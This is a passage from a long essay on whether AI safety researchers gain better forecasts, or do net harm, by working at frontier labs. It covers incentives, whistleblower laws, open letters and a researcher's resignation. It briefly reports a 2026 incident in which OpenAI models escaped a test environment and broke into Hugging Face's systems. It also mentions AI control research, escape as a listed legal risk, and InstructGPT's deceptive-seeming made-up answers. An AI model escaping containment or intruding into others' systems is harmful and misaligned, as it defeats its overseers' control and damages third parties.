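A company can also affect what its researchers believe by choosing what they study. Most people at a lab should expect to speed up an existing research programme instead of starting their own, and the incoming researcher warns in their essay that lab researchers may have an incentive to produce work that suits the leadership's message. In reply, one lab researcher described "a shocking amount of research freedom" but thought this was unusual. AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted, began outside the labs at Redwood Research, and labs later adopted it.

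Rogero's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies used it to make chatbots that people would pay for. Work with a commercial use can still be good safety work, but a company's funding choices can skew the evidence its researchers see. Suppose a company tests twenty safety methods and funds further research on the five that also improve its products. A researcher there will see those five get better but learn little about whether the others would have worked on stronger models. She could become too hopeful even if she judges the evidence she has fairly.

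Ngo described a related habit to Hsu. He thinks many people who build AI in San Francisco were independent enough to take the technology seriously early on, but then pick a number and try to raise it without a clear idea of what they want to achieve. A forecaster in this culture may become very good at predicting that number and neglect things nobody measures.

### Evidence from other industries

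Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. People who opposed the missiles or preferred rival weapons doubted claims of accuracy the most. Engineers who built and tested the guidance systems also had doubts, because they knew how uncertain the measurements were. People who were committed to the missiles but relied on the engineers' results were the most confident.

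If AI labs follow this pattern, people on the training teams should be less certain than managers, salespeople and researchers in other departments. A safety researcher might then become overconfident because she works closely enough with the technology to feel committed to it but doesn't see what goes wrong in the training runs.

But builders don't always see the weaknesses in their work. In a 2005 study of climate modellers, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some were so invested in their models that they had trouble recognising the flaws, while scientists who worked with observations could be more critical. MacKenzie's pattern also concerns how certain people are, and those who are certain may be right. And outsiders can test many AI models themselves, which they couldn't do with a nuclear missile.

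Research on drugs and medical devices gives a better idea of the size of the effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies with different funders. Studies funded by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of manufacturer-funded studies would.

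The manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual checks for bias, so much of the difference in results may come from choices those checks miss, such as which treatment to compare a drug with and which results to publish. AI labs make similar choices, which is a good reason to be cautious about the safety research they publish. The drug studies are weaker evidence about what lab employees privately believe.

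Research on passive smoking bears more directly on beliefs, because it shows how people interpreted much the same evidence. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles and found that 94% of those by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Tobacco companies may have produced this gap by finding scientists who already doubted the harm. AI labs hire many people who already think the technology could be catastrophic, so a gap this large seems unlikely there.

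### Outsiders have incentives too

One of Rogero's readers suggested that people like to believe ordinary deep learning will solve alignment because they can then take enjoyable, well-paid lab jobs without guilt. One of Rogero's critics had heard the same said of theoretical alignment research, which gives people enjoyable jobs at non-profits. The critic found neither argument convincing and accused opponents of the labs of selective cynicism. Someone at a non-profit may lose her funding if she decides the danger is small, and lose friends if she decides a lab is behaving well. The financial pressure is usually far greater at a lab, but the social pressure may be just as strong outside, where it often favours pessimism.

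Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, joined OpenAI after concluding that he couldn't think clearly about frontier labs as new centres of political and economic power without being inside one, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. This was his expectation on joining, so it isn't evidence that the job improved his thinking.

Many lab employees are also openly alarmed. Carlsmith published his double-digit estimate of the chance of catastrophe as he joined Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon warned of extinction when he left the company. An OpenAI employee who opposes any ban or pause on AI development still supported a colleague who had spoken his mind on the subject. Lab work doesn't make everyone complacent, but we can't tell from public statements how many others have become less worried than they should be.

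### Commitments written before joining

Some people try to protect their judgement by deciding in advance when they would leave. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 wrote down personal commitments, some before starting and others as new company policies came up. Some name an event that would make the employee quit, and others leave room for judgement. The employee also committed not to treat pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet. For example, the employee would quit if Anthropic severely or wilfully violated its safety policy or misled the public about it, or if the trust that can appoint most of the company's board were abolished without a good replacement.

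Commitments to leave are more useful when they leave little to interpretation. A critic replied that Anthropic had already misled the public and its own staff about the safety policy, somewhat wilfully though not severely, and that the trust had little real influence. The employee disagreed about the trust. Two people can therefore read the same commitment and disagree about whether its conditions have been met. A company can also weaken a safety policy without violating it, and a commitment to leave after a violation would not cover that. An employee could reduce some of these problems by naming a friend outside the company to judge whether a condition has been met. Forum users have suggested other precautions, such as living on much less than a lab salary and keeping most of one's friends outside the company.

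### Telling distortion from learning

If a researcher becomes less worried after joining a lab, she may simply have learned something. Before she accepts the job, she can use probability theory to check whether she expects evidence alone to change her mind. If she does, she cannot also expect her estimate of the risk to rise or fall on average. Suppose she thinks catastrophe is 30% likely, and that a year at the lab will either raise her estimate to 50% or lower it to 20%. She must then think the fall is twice as likely as the rise, because ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%. If she is almost sure that her estimate will fall to 20%, she should either lower it now or admit that she expects something other than evidence to change her mind.

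A researcher could record her forecasts before joining a lab, with her reasons and what would change her mind. A year later, she should be able to name the evidence behind each change, and an outsider who saw that evidence should shift their views in the same direction. It would be a bad sign if she excused her own company for conduct she criticised in its competitors, or became more confident about questions on which she had seen nothing new. It would also be suspicious if her old views returned soon after she sold her shares and left.

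A fairer comparison would be between Anthropic's risk team and the METR researchers inside the company, who own no shares in it. Both groups could privately answer the same forecasting questions, including whether Anthropic will keep specific safety commitments. If they mostly agreed, financial interest would probably not be distorting the staff's judgement much. If Anthropic's staff consistently trusted their company more and were wrong more often, that would be much stronger evidence of distortion than any resignation letter so far.

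## How better forecasts could reduce risk, and what staff may disclose

A safety researcher's forecasts affect risk only if she, or someone who has heard them, makes a different decision because of them. She could keep her judgement intact and forecast AI progress better than anyone outside her lab without making anyone safer. The third premise of the prediction argument is therefore a claim about decisions, and other people make most of the important ones.

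A safety researcher can usually choose which safety problem to work on, within limits her manager sets, and only she can decide whether to resign or warn someone. Research directors and grant-makers choose problems for many people. A company's executives decide when to publish a result, release a model or pause a training run. Advocacy groups decide what law to ask for, and legislators decide whether to pass it.

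Some of these decisions need much more notice than others. Lab staff seem to have a lead of one to three months on finished models, which could be useful to a researcher because she can change projects within weeks. Laws take longer. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Influencing such a law requires forecasts that look years ahead, and nobody has shown that lab staff make better forecasts of that kind.

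### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something rather than before. In an invented example, a researcher has to choose between two projects. One develops ways to check research done by AI systems, and is worth 10 if AI soon takes over most AI research and 2 if it doesn't. The other is a slow theoretical project worth 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. She thinks the two cases are equally likely.

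| How she chooses | Chance of the better project | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |
| A forecast that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 |
| A forecast that is right 75% of the time | 75% | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 |
| A perfect forecast | 100% | 10 |

Suppose outsiders using public trend lines forecast correctly 60% of the time, and a researcher who takes a lab job forecasts correctly 75% of the time. The job then adds 1.2 to the value of her choice of project. If she can share her forecast with thirty outside researchers who face the same choice, and they believe her, they gain 30 × 1.2 = 36 in total.

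In this example, the number of people who can use a forecast matters more than its accuracy. If she had perfect foresight but had to keep it to herself, it would add only 3.2 to what she could achieve with public trends, while raising thirty outsiders' accuracy from 60% to 62% would add 4.8.

The figure of 36 is probably too high because it assumes that each extra person on a project adds as much as the last. Also, if thirty people follow the same forecast, they will all choose the wrong project a quarter of the time, so a research community might prefer to keep some people on each project.

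A fairly accurate forecast can also be worth nothing. Suppose the researcher is already 90% sure that AI will soon take over AI research, so she chooses the project on checking AI's work, with an expected value of 9.2. She then gets a forecast of "not soon" from a method that is right 75% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the method would produce 225 wrong forecasts of "not soon" and 75 right ones. She should therefore still think the change is 75% likely to come soon and stay with her project. Many people who join labs out of fear are already fairly sure that AI is advancing dangerously fast. Those who would do the same work whether the date was 2028 or 2031 gain little from knowing it more precisely.

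### Confidentiality and the right to criticise

Confidentiality agreements forbid lab staff to reveal the company's private information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even if everything they say is already public.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion piece by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) that argues for stronger protection. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that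 ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but it would not have released him from any confidentiality agreement he had already signed. A former employee in that position can say she expects AI to take over AI research by 2028, but she can't publish the internal results that convinced her. The thirty outside researchers would then have to decide how much to trust her date without seeing the evidence, and people at the labs have publicly given dates that differ by many years.

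A company can remove this obstacle by publishing the figures itself. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November 2026, OpenAI released data on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time in pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss. OpenAI called on other companies to publish the same data and suggested using it to control the pace of AI development. Outsiders can now use the kind of curve that someone might have taken a lab job to see.

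### What whistleblower laws protect

Since 2024, California and the European Union have extended whistleblower protection to some warnings about AI. The table compares their laws with New York's general whistleblower law and Grassley's federal bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI law, since January 2026 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the AI law's transparency rules |
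| California's general law | All employees | Violations of any law, including the AI law |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| EU directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act |
| US federal bill, not in force | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities; violations of federal law; failure to respond to a specific danger to the public |

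California has the most detailed rules. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count. New York's law covers a serious danger to even one person.

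Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the July 2026 attack, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected the employee for warning the government. To be protected in California, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect far more damage than anyone seems to have reported from the attack.

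According to the statute's next section on Counsel Stack, the protected employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A developer may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and normally show the reports to directors every quarter.

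If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. LawAI doubts that the state's penalty will deter retaliation. The fine is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large", although an employee can also win damages in court.

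California's AI law does not protect contractors, although LawAI says labs often use them to test models for dangers. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from the protections among the changes to the bill. It is unclear which employees have the fuller protection. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to safety probably do. A capabilities researcher without safety duties might not, even though she may know more than they do about the pace of progress.

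The European AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of AI companies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). But protection against retaliation for reporting violations of the AI Act began only on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Before then, the EU's whistleblower directive protected people only if their report concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection, as the law firm Kinstellar explains. Some countries may also apply the new rules late, according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

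These protections do little for someone who wants to share a forecast. Suppose an employee learns that her lab's next model will probably do most of the lab's research within a year. California's fuller protection would apply only if she had a covered job and good reason to believe that the model poses one of the listed dangers. Even then, this law would protect her if she told the attorney general, but not if she told outside researchers or a newspaper.

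### People who keep quiet by choice

Some people may keep their forecasts private even when they are free to publish. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has suggested that the better someone's model of how future AI will work, the less likely they are to talk about it, because they fear speeding up progress if they are right. People then argue about strategy and timelines without discussing the models behind their opinions, which makes the discussion abstract and confused. Herd offers this as a theory and gives no data.

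If he is right, someone who joins a lab could learn more and forecast better, but also have more reason to keep what she learns to herself, which would make her less useful as a forecaster.

One reader replied that most alignment researchers worry too much about this. The reader argued that capabilities researchers outnumber them by more than ten to one, so an idea they keep secret will probably occur to someone else within months. Secrecy would then slow capabilities research only a little, and alignment research much more. The reader advised people to publish forecasts about methods that several capabilities teams were already working on.

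This reply is most convincing when a forecast doesn't reveal how to achieve what it predicts. A company can't learn how to automate AI research from a prediction that AI will take over most of it by 2028. It might learn how from an explanation of which training method will make this possible, but outsiders would need the same explanation to judge the prediction. The people who know most about progress may therefore have to choose between publishing a forecast that others can't check and including details that could help competitors.

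### Joining to raise the alarm

Even if staff must keep most forecasts to themselves, a defender of lab work could still want someone inside who would speak up in an emergency. Rogero has some sympathy for this idea but doubts that a newcomer could fill that role well. Besides his warning that labs keep sensitive information for senior staff, he thinks a person can blow the whistle only once. Even if the law stops the company from firing her, the company can keep her away from sensitive work afterwards, so she may wait for stronger evidence until it is too late. He also expects no single tipping point, so a danger that seems obvious at the lab may not persuade politicians or the public.

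Lab staff gave two widely reported warnings in 2026. More than a thousand employees signed a cautious letter in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a much blunter message.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for people to understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. An early copy had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and a September copy had 1,386. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

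In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi thought an open letter from lab employees showed beyond doubt that many of them expected automated research to accelerate soon and were terrified of what might follow. Outsiders had heard this from individuals, but now they could see how many people were willing to sign their names to it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another AI company, said he signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

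The letter gave no dates or private figures, and stated that it was "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". This counts against the argument that working inside a lab helps researchers predict progress, because the signatories included some of the people with the best access to the labs' results. Some of their individual comments count against it more strongly. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace of progress a shock. His colleague Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, said that progress kept surprising her every few months, however often she updated her predictions.

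The signatories also disagreed about what to do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. As Zvi pointed out, the letter asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) nevertheless reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

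OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, so it doesn't show what happens to employees who say something their company dislikes. It did lead outside forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to spend most of the following week on ideas for regulation, which they published as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In November, two of them made a more specific proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research.

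Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a stronger policy in place. Their proposal shows how a forecast can lead to a request for a law. They made it from outside the labs, and the disclosures they call for would give every forecaster figures that only employees can see now.

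### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, having worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic for four months. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they must stay in the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He added that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

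Jacob Coxon revealed no secret results. He rejects the label "whistleblower" in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* and says he only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that pressure to win would make companies cut corners later.

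Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought this public support distinguished Coxon's departure from earlier resignations. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors the company's AI agents, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

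Outsiders learned less from the estimates than from who gave them. Nolan notes that machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure was close to that 10% and covers ten years, while Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" covers about four. One employee said more than 10% and another said 70%. Readers could tell that lab staff were seriously worried, but they had little help in deciding which estimate to believe.

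### How Rogero's objections held up

People listened to Coxon despite his low rank. He had even seen important results within months of joining OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, he tried its first reasoning model on a crossword in late 2023. But his 2026 warning didn't depend on anything only he had seen. Marks's remark about seniority fits Rogero's view that the most worrying evidence is at the top, but it has other explanations. For example, Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company. Someone who joins a lab to find decisive evidence still has no successful example to follow.

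Coxon gave up his inside access when he resigned, as Rogero would expect. Until then he had assumed governments would slow AI development if necessary, and an assumption like that can lead a person to put off speaking. But people can warn the public more than once if they don't reveal secrets. Kokotajlo signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 and helped write *AI 2027* a year later, and Hubinger and Marks spoke while keeping their jobs. Their cases don't show what would happen to an employee who disclosed confidential evidence of danger.

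Rogero was partly right to doubt that outsiders could be persuaded. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and China dismissed American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired Coxon's courage but thought predictions of doom were irresponsible. Some supporters of faster AI development saw the resignation as part of a plot to get regulation that would favour the biggest companies.

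Many other people took Coxon seriously. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, the response in Congress was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from lab staff. Coxon had no new evidence, but the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had given the public something they could check. He had also left two months before his Anthropic shares would vest, so he couldn't gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

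People took both warnings seriously because they came from people who worked at labs. That is an argument for having worked at one, but the benefit is credibility, which a person can have without a causal model of AI progress. Coxon's credibility came partly from three years of making models more capable, the kind of work that opponents of the labs consider most harmful.

### What had changed by December

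The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Amodei urged a slower pace in an essay published on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could ask companies to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send in government auditors.

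Coxon wasn't responsible for all of this. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that members of Congress had proposed independent audits and a mandatory way to shut down advanced AI systems in July. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, but the legislature must have passed it before Coxon's post. The Hugging Face attack was also still affecting the debate. Two House members cited it on 9 September when they announced a bill on controlling AI agents.

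In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass his whistleblower bill quickly through the Senate by unanimous consent. The November elections changed the prospects for AI laws in general. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks Congress might find majorities that large for whistleblower protection, but not yet for rules strong enough to slow the race.

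In a second essay, published around the start of December, Amodei asked for a law that would provide for independently audited risk reports and for evaluators with access like an employee's. Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully kept their promises of such access because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

Wiblin believes the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He expects it will take another event at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him, and he wants people to draft good laws before that happens. The people drafting them would benefit from knowing whether they have three months or three years. A lab employee who knew might be able to tell them, if her company let her.

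## Whether a safety researcher's work at a lab does net harm

Suppose a lab employee's forecast gives lawmakers three extra months to prepare for dangerous AI systems. If her work at the lab also brings those systems four months closer, the lawmakers have one month less to prepare than if she had never joined. Rogero thinks most safety jobs do more harm than good. So does Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training programme for new safety researchers. They argue that safety staff speed up AI, produce findings that companies use to build stronger models, and make reckless companies look careful. Ellen adds that managers can move safety staff to other work.

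### Speeding up AI

Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks alignment researchers have already sped up AI a great deal. In *What just happened?* he describes how they helped build the first popular chatbots. When Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that this was alignment research, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

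OpenAI also trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that safety researchers had helped develop. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had found that its labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. Beth Barnes of METR says the result is probably inflated, because the smaller model was trained on labellers' preferences.

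Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on feedback training, thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo finds this hard to believe, given how much feedback training helped the smaller model.

Christiano also defends the work with the overhang argument. If researchers hold back an easy improvement, investment and computing power keep growing, so AI improves more suddenly when someone finally makes that improvement. He thinks avoiding feedback training would have slowed progress at first, but that people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. On this view, a safety researcher who speeds up AI today may slow the later, more dangerous stage.

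The argument works only if something else will limit progress later. Ngo complains that people in AI safety have used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of AI, each time assuming that some other shortage would slow progress. Chips were the main remaining shortage. Ngo heard Sam Altman argue that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang, and later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

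Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and says judging this would take large-scale reasoning he can't do reliably. His history covers a few unusually influential people at a time when language models received far less funding. An ordinary recruit in 2026 would probably affect the pace of AI progress much less. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the AI Security Institute, has said safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thinks the benefits outweigh the harm in many cases, but found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day".

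### Safety findings in better products

A company can use a safety finding even if the researcher only meant to reduce risk. Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. He adds that studying a dangerous ability may give colleagues ideas for building it. Rogero thinks a lab will use its researchers' work to advance capabilities if it can. He also warns that a researcher may not be free to share an important safety insight with other companies. Her employer could then use the finding immediately while other labs' models stayed unsafe.

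Companies may also prefer safety projects that make their models more capable. A forum user reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI alignment researcher, had said OpenAI is heavily biased towards such work, though the wording is the user's and Gao may have put it more mildly. The user cited this to support a broader claim, that safety teams at most labs mainly reassure the public and make models obedient enough to be useful. An interpretability researcher called that claim very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI. The researcher thought much depends on whether a team looks for useful work that the company won't resist, such as stopping its models from helping bioterrorists.

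Even if OpenAI has this bias, its safety work might do more good than harm. One defender of lab research argued that refusing all safety work with commercial uses would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for a small delay. Another researcher replied that plenty of topics improve safety without making models generally more capable. Someone who joins a lab can choose such a topic only if her manager agrees, and such a bias would make that agreement harder to get.

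Safety and capabilities work may overlap most in what companies call automated alignment research, which means training AI systems to do alignment work. Ngo points out that a model better at alignment research will usually be better at capabilities research too. Defenders reply that this training may improve a model's alignment research more than its capabilities research, so it could still help. Neither side has measured how much the two skills overlap.

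### Making a company look careful

Safety-washing means using safety work or safety staff to make a company look more careful than it is. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen urges 80,000 Hours to consider how labs use alignment work in their marketing. He thinks this marketing helps labs avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers, some of whom will then work on capabilities. One reader added that when 80,000 Hours recommends jobs at the labs, its own good reputation improves theirs.

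Test results can mislead people in a similar way. Many benchmarks are meant to measure safety separately from general ability, but *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many of them correlate strongly with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher "safety" score and appear to have made progress on safety. An honest employee could contribute to this misleading impression without exaggerating anything.

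Another of Ellen's readers replied that someone less qualified would take the job and the safety-washing would continue, only slightly less effectively. Safety staff can also use their credibility against a company, as Hubinger and Marks did when they publicly supported Coxon. The harm therefore depends partly on whether the employee is willing to criticise her employer, because a forecaster who keeps her worst results confidential lends the company her reputation without warning anyone.

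### Being moved to other work

A researcher may accept a safety job and later find that her manager wants something else. Ellen says such an employee can either comply or lose her job. Ellen also points out how much the companies changed: DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, OpenAI formed a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable.

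Ellen had heard a third-hand rumour that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini for launch, but could not confirm it.

A safety researcher could plan to resign if the company moves her to product work, and a written commitment made before joining would make her more likely to follow through. Resigning limits the harm but doesn't undo it, because the company keeps the code and methods she has already produced. The risk also depends on the job. A company can easily reassign an engineer who trains models for safety experiments, but a specialist in AI law has few skills the training teams could use.

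### Understanding progress and causing it

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, thinks capability gains usually come first when researchers work out how AI systems operate. He expects the inside of a large model to be a mess of coincidences and makeshift solutions that happen to work. Researchers would have to untangle that mess to direct the system safely, and along the way they would notice where it is inefficient or works against itself. Somebody could fix those faults long before anyone knew how to control the system's goals, so alignment research would always lag behind capabilities.

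Soares is talking mainly about mechanistic interpretability, and he is making a prediction, not reporting a measurement. One researcher replied that interpretability had so far given capabilities researchers few useful ideas, and compared the work to an economist getting to know a random group of citizens very well. The economist might learn something useful, but would do better to study interest rates and tariffs. The researcher said past advances came from thinking at that broader level. For example, the Chinchilla team corrected a mistake in how developers divided their training budgets, and the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, looked for a design that would suit the way computers were developing.

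This reply is reassuring about interpretability but weakens the prediction argument. A forecaster has to work at the broader level, because a causal model of AI progress consists of facts about training budgets, hardware and methods. A developer can plan a training run with the same Chinchilla formula that a forecaster uses. Ngo says the earlier scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues did much to convince academics that general AI was plausible. He first criticised Dario Amodei, one of its authors, for being unwilling to withhold it, but withdrew the criticism after seeing more evidence.

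Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind shows how one researcher's understanding can help change a rival lab's direction. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't say so, but he told his new colleagues that they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving didn't need to reveal a secret, because knowing which approach worked was enough. Someone who joined a lab to learn what drives progress would take the same kind of knowledge to her next job.

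#### What capabilities work has taught alignment researchers

The same overlap can also help safety. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* argues that people can't align a kind of system they have never seen. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because every conclusion depended on guesses about what advanced AI would look like. Language models gave alignment researchers something real to study. InstructGPT, for example, confidently made up answers to questions it couldn't answer. Researchers could study this as an early case of something like deception, and companies had a commercial reason to fix it.

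One of Soares's readers made a similar point, arguing that the Wright brothers learned to steer by building better gliders. By the end of 1902, the brothers had tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel, made over a thousand glides, and could control a glider in every direction. The comparison is less comforting for very powerful AI, because a glider that goes out of control endangers its pilot, while Soares fears a system that nobody can stop after its first serious failure.

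Critics of the "capabilities research is good" argument say that most of this research doesn't aim at understanding. One compared it to testing an engine and learning only whether it ran better or worse than expected. To find out why, an engineer would need to measure the heat and pressure inside. The argument's author replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet.

Faster progress also leaves less time to solve alignment. One reader asked whether it would be better to have ten years and see the relevant kind of AI only in the last two, or to have six years and see it throughout. If a year of research without such AI is worth half as much as a year with it, the two are equal, since 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6. If it is worth more than half, the slower path is better. In 2026 researchers already have powerful language models to study, so they would gain less from seeing the next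 generation sooner than they gained from seeing the first.

#### Forecasters outside the labs

People can also use forecasting skills to speed up AI without joining a lab. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, where they had studied what AI systems could and couldn't do, to found Mechanize. Besiroglu and Erdil had also helped correct the Chinchilla formula. Mechanize planned to sell simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to help develop the abilities AI systems lacked. Its stated aim was to fully automate the economy.

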